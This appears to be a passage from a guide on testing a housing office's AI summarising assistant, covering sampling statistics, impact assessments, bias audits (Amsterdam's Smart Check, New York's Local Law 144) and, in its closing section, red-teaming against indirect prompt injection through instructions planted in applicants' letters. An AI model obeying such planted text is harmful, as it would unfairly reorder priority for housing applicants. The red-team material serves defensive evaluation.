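| Summaries checked | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
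| 200 | 0 | 2% | 13% |
| 400 | 3 | 4% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4% | 98% |

A small sample can still keep bad systems out if the office sets the pass mark properly, but it will also reject good ones. With 400 summaries, an assistant twice as good as the limit requires would fail more often than it passed, and the office might waste months improving a system that was already good enough. This is the main argument for paying for the larger test.

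These figures assume a single attempt. If the assistant fails on 400 summaries and the office retests it unchanged on 400 new ones, the chance that an assistant with a 2% error rate passes at least once doubles to about 8%. After ten attempts it is about 34%. The assurance case should therefore list every test that the office or its vendor ran, including the ones the assistant failed.

### When the test finds nothing

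Some failures are so serious that the office hopes to see none. For instance, a summary might include medical details from another applicant's file. Suppose the officers check 520 summaries for this and find no cases.

If the true rate of such mix-ups is p, the chance of a clean result on n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate the office can't rule out at the 95% level is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, that rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 cases the exact figure is about 0.57%. In a year with 40,000 applications, the clean result is compatible with nearly 230 mix-ups.

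Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same number because it is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that developers use to test models. Kaur notes that the underlying mathematics goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Clean results can be strong evidence when the failure would be fairly common. If a faulty system fails 1% of the time, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure, and AdvBench has well over 299 cases.

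The test is much less able to detect rare failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 40 households a year, a test on 520 cases would still show no failures about 59% of the time. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 cases with no failures. For 0.01%, it would need about 30,000, which is three-quarters of a year's applications and more than any office would have two people read.

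Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms people should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests. The office might show, for example, that its software opens one applicant's file at a time and clears the assistant's memory between files. That design would then be the main evidence, and the 520 clean summaries would be a useful check that it works.

### Cases that resemble one another

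All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, so that the result on one gives no information about the next. Test sets often break this assumption. A tester might write 52 letters and make ten versions of each by changing the names and dates, giving 520 cases. An assistant that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

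design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would be about as informative. For the 520 letters in groups of ten, a clean result gives these approximate upper bounds:

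| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.6% |

The tester can't tell from a clean result which row applies, because when every case passes there is no variation from which to estimate ρ. The tester can estimate it from an earlier version of the system that sometimes failed. Otherwise, it is safer to count only the 52 original letters. Running the same letter ten times raises the same problem, because it doesn't add new applicants to the test. Repeated runs are still worth doing, since language models can give different answers to the same input and the office should know how much its summaries vary.

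Drawing individual applications at random from last year's files mostly avoids the difficulty. Even if many applicants use the same charity's template letter, it will appear in the sample about as often as it does in real work. The difficulty remains if the office saves effort by taking every application from five chosen weeks or from two of its branches.

The same caution applies to large published totals. Gardner reports 151,872 chatbot answers about 63 election races, an average of about 2,400 per race. For a claim about races in general, a ρ of only 0.01 would cut the effective sample to about 6,000, which is still large. But the error rates come from a smaller sample taken in October, and readers can't work out an interval for them because the announcement doesn't give that sample's size.

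### Testing the system that people use

A good sample and careful scoring help little if the test ran on a different system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that must match real use before a test supports a claim about the system in service: the thing tested, the conditions, the cases sampled and the measures. The paper covers AI agents that pursue goals and use tools on their own, but the list applies just as well to an assistant that writes summaries.

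Testers can easily test the wrong system because people use one name for several. "Claude" can mean the consumer app or the same company's model reached through a developer interface, which lets other software send text to the model. The app may add standing instructions, web searches and safeguards that the developer interface lacks.

This difference affects how to read the results of the seven-chatbot voting test. In the October sample, 13.9% of answers on the practicalities of voting were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or a required step. According to Gardner, one in three answers from Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. The announcement names the products but doesn't say whether the researchers used the public versions or developer interfaces. If some of Claude's answers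 came through a developer interface, they may have lacked safeguards that voters would get in the app.

A tester can check whether the interface matters by putting the same questions to Claude through the developer interface and the web interface on the same day. In an invented example, a tester asks 200 questions, and Claude gets 60 wrong on both interfaces, 8 wrong only on the developer interface and 5 wrong only on the web. The error rates are 34% and 32.5%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +5 percentage points. A gap of that size could not explain an error rate of one in three. A dozen questions would be too few to settle whether the interface matters.

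An article in the Las Vegas Sun in March 2024 described an earlier test in which experts rated half of AI models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces, which they acknowledged don't always give the same answers as the web versions. Meta objected that its model Llama 2, which had invented a service for voting by text message, was meant for developers, not the public. The article pointed out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2. Both points can be right, since each of those chatbots is a separate system that its owner would need to test.

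One way to deal with this problem is to vary the test conditions on purpose. For *AI and Elections*, the US organisation States United put voting questions to Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. It also used a free ChatGPT account. Comparing the two Google conditions shows whether a user's history affects the answers, which a test from a fresh account would miss. States United also found that Google AI's output had changed, more for election questions than for others, so even a well-matched result can go out of date.

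The housing office is likely to have the opposite mismatch. It reaches the model through a paid connection, so a vendor's figures from the consumer app may reflect safeguards that the office doesn't have. The office should run its test through its own software, with its own instructions and settings, and on scanned letters as they arrive. It should also check whether the assistant keeps information between sessions. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that does can become a different system from one week to the next without any declared update.

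They also distinguish between the model, the agent built around it, and the wider system that includes the agent's human operators. The omission test examines only the assistant, so it doesn't show whether housing officers, who make the decisions, would notice an omission and open the file. To test that, the office could give some officers a set of past applications with a decisive fact deleted from some of the summaries, and compare their decisions with those of officers who had only the full files. The 2% limit might be stricter than necessary if the officers caught most of the omissions. If they caught almost none, the office would have to treat each omission as a probable wrong decision.

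### Seventeen deployers in Singapore

Few deployers have staff who can do all this, and some will hire a testing firm. Singapore tried this arrangement on a larger scale in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit, organised the pilot with its owner, Singapore's media and technology regulator, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. They paired organisations that were already using generative AI, which produces text or images, with specialist testers. Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part, from Singapore and eight other places.

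The organisers thought too much testing focused on the safety of the underlying models and too little on whether finished applications worked. The AI Verify Foundation explains that an application can fail at more points than the model alone, because its builders have connected the model to existing data and processes.

The participants rarely found suitable test data and had to create much of it. Using language models as scorers took skill, and the scores needed checking against human judgement. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports the organisers' view that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This fits the housing example, where only an experienced officer can say which fact in a file is decisive. It also means that hiring a testing firm won't save the office most of those 670 hours.

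A successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 to continue pairing deployers with testers. The organisers also drew up a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes the kit's first version, which covered four risks: invented content, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. The last two are relevant to the housing office's claims about access to records and planted text. That version did not cover omissions, so an office that tested only for these four risks could get good results from an assistant that regularly left out the fact that should have decided the case.

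## Impact assessments and the tests that check them

A general testing kit covers the risks that its developers thought of, and the housing office's applicants may face others. The office can look for these with an impact assessment. It should also use the assessment to decide which groups to compare when checking its second claim, that the assistant's advice does not disadvantage protected groups.

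### From description to decision

Published methods differ in detail, but most take an organisation through roughly the same six steps. In the housing office they might go like this:

1. Describe the use. The assistant summarises each application and advises on priority, and an officer decides.
2. List the people it could affect. They include the applicants, their children and everyone further down the waiting list.
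3. Foresee harms. The assistant might rank people born abroad too low because their letters are short or translated.
4. Rate each harm. A family that wrongly loses priority could spend another year in temporary housing, so the harm is severe, though nobody knows how likely it is.
5. Choose safeguards. Officers must open the full file before they give anyone low priority, and applicants can appeal.
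6. Decide whether to go ahead, run a trial, change the system or drop it.

The harms, their ratings and the effect of the safeguards are all predictions. An entry such as "risk of bias: low" records somebody's opinion, and it becomes evidence about the assistant only when the office runs a test that could prove it wrong. The assessment is still worth doing first, because without it the office would have to guess which tests to run.

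### Canada, ISO and the European Union

Canadian federal departments have to fill in the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored puts the project in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off the risk score, and the project drops to 45%, which is Level II.

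Departments that do not know the answer to a question are instructed to select the option with the lowest score. This works against the purpose of the assessment, because a team that has studied its system carelessly may get a lower risk level than a team that has studied it well. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they check that the answers match the system they built. This check does not show whether the answers about harm were right. The directive behind the tool separately requires departments to test the system and monitor its outcomes.

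ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is international guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment. It covers effects on individuals, groups and society, and complements the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It has no scoring formula like Canada's, so two organisations could follow it and rate the same harm differently.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must complete the assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, and list the groups it may affect and the specific harms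 it may cause. They must also explain their human oversight and what they will do if a harm occurs, and notify a regulator of the results. Article 27 does not require the assessment to include test results.

Deployers may reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the impact assessment to data protection. Such an assessment could miss problems like an office that holds all its data lawfully but gives worse advice to applicants born abroad.

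The duty does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments moved the start date for this class of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### High-impact AI in the US government

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment and pre-deployment tests for every "high-impact" use of AI. An agency that cannot inspect the model can test it by querying the service and studying its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief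 AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances.

OMB defines a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that a use is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for decisions about access to public housing. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

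In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally does not qualify for the required checks. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains OPM's reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data and logic provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can heavily influence who gets a job and still escape those checks. Canada avoids this dispute because its directive covers systems that merely support a decision (Government of Canada, 2025).

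The housing assistant would raise the same question. The office can test whether officers review the assistant's advice independently by checking how often they reject wrong advice. If an agency answers the question only by reading its own procedures, its answer is another untested prediction.

Reclassifying a system can also be an easy way to meet a deadline. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, while several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. The Department of Energy reclassified two of its uses as not high-impact. That may have been correct, as one was ordinary office software.

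### Tests for predicted harms

Each prediction in the housing office's assessment needs its own kind of test.

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is equally accurate for people born abroad | Compare error rates by group | The assistant misses many more qualifying applicants in one group |
| Country of birth does not influence the advice | Paired cases that differ only in country of birth | The advice changes, mostly in one direction |
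| Officers will catch bad advice | A trial with real officers and some deliberately wrong advice | Officers follow most of the wrong advice |
| Applicants will use the appeal route | Consult applicants and watch some of them try it | They cannot find it, or they fear the consequences |

To make paired cases, the office might take 500 past applications and copy each one with only the country of birth changed. Suppose the advice is the same for both versions in 470 pairs. In the other 30, the assistant ranks the applicant born abroad lower 23 times and higher 7 times. If country of birth made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.5% of the time. Some of the 30 differences are probably the model's usual variation between runs, but that variation should favor each version equally often.

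Paired cases reveal only the effect of the words the tester changed. If the assistant gives too little weight to short, translated letters, it does so equally for both versions of such a letter, so the pair shows no difference. The office would have to compare real groups of applicants to find this problem.

The trial with officers works like the one with deleted facts, except that the office plants wrong advice. If officers overrule the advice in only 10 of 40 past cases, they catch about a quarter of such errors, and the office can't rely on their review to make the remaining risk low.

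When consulted, people who have waited for housing may think of harms that no officer would, and they can judge whether an appeal form is usable. They can't tell the office how often the assistant is wrong, but their answers may still contradict the assessment. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of AI in these decisions. An office that had predicted "appeals will reassure applicants" would have to reconsider that prediction.

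### Approval rates and error rates

Suppose the assistant recommends priority for 30% of applicants born abroad and 42% of those born in the country. The ratio of the two rates is 30/42, or 0.71. A ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is usually treated as a warning sign, a rule of thumb that US government agencies adopted for employment in 1978. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. If 30% of the first group and 42% of the second really qualify for priority, an assistant that got every case right would also have a ratio of 0.71.

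Equal approval rates can be just as misleading. In this invented example, officers have judged from the full files who qualifies:

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualify for priority | 400 | 400 |
| Qualify, and the assistant recommends them | 280 | 360 |
| Do not qualify, but the assistant recommends them | 120 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 40% | 40% |
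| Share of qualifying applicants whom the assistant misses | 30% | 10% |

The ratio of approval rates is exactly 1, yet qualifying applicants born abroad are three times as likely to be refused. The office can find this disparity only if officers read the files, which is as slow as the omission test. It also has to trust the officers' judgement of who qualifies. If the officers share the assistant's bias, the error rates will look equal when they are not.

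Small groups make the results less certain. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.66 to 0.78, entirely below four-fifths. If only 50 applicants were born abroad and 15 of them get a recommendation, the interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.09, so the assistant could be treating them much worse than the others or slightly better. The miss rate is even less certain because it counts only the people who qualify. If 20 of the 50 qualify and the assistant misses 4, the miss rate is 20%, but the true figure could be from about 6% to 44%. The office should not report such results as "no disparity found". It could draw extra files from the group or pool several years of them.

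### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's tests of its predictions about Smart Check, a welfare model, are unusually well documented. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing which welfare applications to investigate. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation could delay payments to people who needed the money. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, work began in 2019. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

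The city completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The entry also predicted that the model would judge applications better than staff did, cause fewer unnecessary investigations, and treat groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to remove variables such as age, but in March 2022 it still called for the project to stop. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that the council also objected to the lack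 of transparency and democratic control.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
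| Share flagged | Everyone the model flags, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. No adjustment could have closed every gap while the model still made mistakes. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If the model had flagged the same share of each group, and the same proportion of those flags had been wrong, the share of applicants wrongly flagged would have been equal in both groups. But a smaller share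 of the non-Dutch group was blameless, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch applicant.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew and that full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before.

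The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed scrutiny. The bias had also reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

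The training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations, may be part of the explanation. More than half of those cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports thinks this led the city to set the threshold for flagging someone too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

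Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left the city without a direct comparison between the two. Lighthouse Reports gives the more detailed account of performance, based on group totals that the city supplied, though the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

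"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the bias. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% interval around that 22% difference would run from women being 7% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to women being about 62% more likely. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the interval would run from about 4% to 43% more likely, which would exclude equal rates for men and women.

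In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thinks the city used every recommended tool and still pressed on with something "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone easily noticing. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result, since the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact people in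 person.

Others thought the process had merit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, liked that the city had tested whether the model would work instead of assuming it would, and wanted about another year to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose own bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

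The pilot worked as a test because the city had made specific predictions, and the results from live cases cast enough doubt on them to stop the city from adopting the model permanently. The assessments and earlier tests had not done that. But the pilot exposed real applicants to investigation, and better testing would not answer the Participation Council's main objection. If it is wrong to profile people because they ask for help, it is still wrong when the errors are spread evenly. A deployer should decide whether such profiling is acceptable before it pays for the tests.

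### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires one kind of group comparison, an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to mandate such an audit. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that employers must commission an audit every year, post a summary on their website and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

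Under the city's rules, the auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and calculates a ratio like the 0.71 above. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors do not have to measure error rates or compare results by age or disability. A hiring tool with the hidden disparity in the invented housing table would get a perfect ratio.

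In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

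In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

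Weak enforcement also limits what anyone can learn from the audits that employers do post. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, so the published audits may leave out the worst cases.

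## Red-team results

The housing office's third claim is that text planted in applicants' documents cannot steer the assistant. Tests on last year's applications provide little evidence for this, because probably few of those applicants, if any, planted such text. The assistant could summarise all 1,000 sampled files correctly and still raise the priority of the first applicant who hid an instruction in a letter. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an attempt to steer an AI system through content it reads while doing a task. To find out whether such an attack works, the office needs a red team, people who will deliberately try it.

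Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. Majumdar et al. think AI developers have since narrowed the practice to looking for flaws in models, and that a red team should also question the system around the model and whether the job needs AI at all.

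### From threat model to retest

The exercise starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, access, knowledge and time. The office might model the attacker as an applicant who wants a higher priority, can submit letters and forms, and has never seen the assistant's instructions. A paid adviser who submits hundreds of applications and learns from the outcomes would be more dangerous and justify a longer exercise.

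The scope then specifies which version of the assistant the team will attack and what the team must leave alone. The team should work on a copy of the system with invented applicants, so that no real household loses its place. A penetration test covers break-ins through ordinary software flaws.

Both people and programs can make red-team attempts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual work as slow, costly and hard to repeat often, while programs can make many attempts cheaply. OpenAI gives a similar reason in *GPT-Red* (2026) for training a model to attack its other models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports Gray Swan's view that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models, because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than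 fooling a chatbot.

Who is on a red team affects what it finds. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) cites criticisms that members of in-house teams are too alike and favour the developer's own list of harms. The paper describes three exercises that recruited outsiders, including one with 457 US residents for NIST's ARIA pilot and another in Singapore that covered nine countries and languages. An office whose applicants write in several languages would want testers who can write in those languages.

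Before the first attempt, the office should write down what counts as a success. It could run each application with and without the planted text and count a success if the advised priority rises by at least one band. A slightly more sympathetic summary is harder to score, and an officer would have to judge it. The scoring method can change the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for indirect prompt injection, a language model scored 19.6% of the attacks as successful, while a rule-based check scored 15.4% as successful.

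When the team finds a fault, Majumdar and colleagues want the organisation to record it, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not caused new problems. The retest needs new attempts as well as the old ones, because a repair may block only the wording the team used. A repair can also do harm. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training AI agents on more of these attacks left them easier to hijack. The office should also repeat its omission test, since an assistant that has learned to ignore suspicious sentences may start to leave out decisive facts.

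### One failure against many clean results

Suppose a tester's letter raises an invented applicant's priority, and does so again in six of ten repeat runs. The third claim, as the office wrote it, is then false, even if every other attempt fails. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof".

The repeat runs guard against scoring mistakes. If the procedure reports a false success only 1% of the time, a reproduced finding is about 100 times as likely if the assistant can be steered as if it can't. The repeat runs also show how reliable the attack is, since the same letter may steer a language model on one run and fail on the next.

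A clean result can mean either that the assistant resists this kind of attack or that the team was not good enough to find one that works. Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that had nearly stopped a fixed attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adjusted to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) therefore designed attacks around the defences it was testing. The housing office could likewise tell its testers which safeguards the assistant has, even though a real applicant would have to guess.

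### What a clean campaign is worth

Kaur shows how to use the likelihood ratio to calculate how strongly a clean red-team result supports the claim that the system is safe. Good and Turing's measure of evidence is based on the same ratio. "Safe" here means that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a strong team may sometimes break even a safe system.

Two red-team campaigns could both succeed against 90% of unsafe systems. The first might also succeed against 10% of safe systems, and the second against 85%.

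| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result if the system is unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a clean result if the system is safe | 90% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" | 9 | 1.5 |
| The same in bits | 3.17 | 0.58 |
| Probability that the system is unsafe after a clean result, starting from 50% | 10% | 40% |

Bits are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so each bit doubles the odds. Five clean results from the second campaign total 2.92 bits, nearly as much as one clean result from the first. Reporting only the 90% success rate would make the two campaigns look equally good.

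If the second campaign breaks the assistant, that still refutes an absolute claim that no one can steer it. But the office learns almost nothing about whether the assistant is worse than an acceptable one, because the campaign breaks most acceptable assistants too.

A red-team campaign that distinguishes safe from unsafe systems well can replace a lot of routine testing. If unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to match the first campaign's 3.17 bits of evidence.

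These figures treat the whole campaign as one trial. A tester who makes a hundred attempts usually bases each one on earlier results, so the attempts are not independent. Counting them as a hundred trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. A second trial means starting again without shared notes, using a different tester or, for a program, a different random starting point.

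When the question is how often a system fails, a single failure can be weaker evidence than a clean result, or even count in the system's favour. Suppose a fixed test has 520 independent prompts, and unsafe systems fail on 1% of prompts while safe ones fail on 0.5%. No failures would be 3.78 bits of evidence that the system is safe. One failure would still be 2.77 bits of evidence that it is safe, because an unsafe system would be expected to fail about five times. If the failure rates were instead 0.1% for unsafe systems and 0.05% for safe ones, one failure would be 0.63 bits of evidence that the system is unsafe, while no failures would be only 0.38 bits of evidence that it is safe.

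Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and builds on the same 1983 work as the rule of three. The 90%, 85% and 10% are illustrations and don't come from measurements of any real red team. An organisation using the method has to find its own figures.

### Positive controls

To measure how often its testers would catch an unsafe system, the office needs a positive control, a system it knows is unsafe. It could make weakened copies of the assistant and give them to the testers without saying which copies are weak. AI laboratories often build such systems, but Kaur says almost none report how often their testers succeed against these systems.

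Suppose the testers break nine of ten weakened copies. Their success rate is 90%, but with only ten copies the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate is 55%, and we still assume that the testers break 10% of safe systems, the likelihood ratio for a clean campaign falls from 9 (3.17 bits) to 2 (1 bit).

The weakened copies used as controls also have to be about as hard to break as the real system. If the office removes every safeguard from them, even a poor tester will succeed, and the 90% won't show how well the same tester would do against a subtle fault.

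The success rate against safe systems is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a system is safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit where no estimate is available. This is cautious because a higher rate makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety.

Ten two-day campaigns against controls would take twenty days of skilled work before anyone tested the real assistant. A testing firm could spread the cost by measuring its success rate once for several similar customers, but each customer would have to show that its system resembles the controls. Automated campaigns are cheaper to repeat, but their success rate applies only to the program that ran them.

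### The cost of a wrong decision

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives the requirement from a standard rule of decision theory, under which an organisation should go ahead only if the expected cost of using an unsafe system is no greater than the expected cost of delaying a safe one. For a clean result, this gives

required ratio = (cost of using an unsafe system ÷ cost of a needless delay) × prior odds that the system is unsafe.

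Suppose the office thinks that using a steerable assistant would be 20 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the assistant is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The prior odds are 1, so the office needs a likelihood ratio of at least 20. Two clean campaigns with a ratio of 9 each would give a combined ratio of 81, which is enough. If the testers' true success rate were only 55%, each clean campaign would have a ratio of 2, and the office would need five clean campaigns, which would give a combined ratio of 32.

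If the office had started with good reason to put the chance of a fault at only 20%, the prior odds would be 1 to 4 and the required ratio would fall to 5. One campaign with a ratio of 9 would be enough. The prior can therefore matter as much as the testing, and an office keen to launch may be tempted to choose a low prior. The office should record the prior and the costs, with its reasons, before the exercise begins.

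Running more campaigns also gives a safe system more chances to fail. If testers break 10% of safe systems in each campaign, a safe system has about a 41% chance of failing at least one of five campaigns. The office should decide beforehand what it would do if that happened.

### Two public competitions

The largest red-team exercises with published results are competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran for a month in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models acting as agents with simulated tools in 44 invented settings. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

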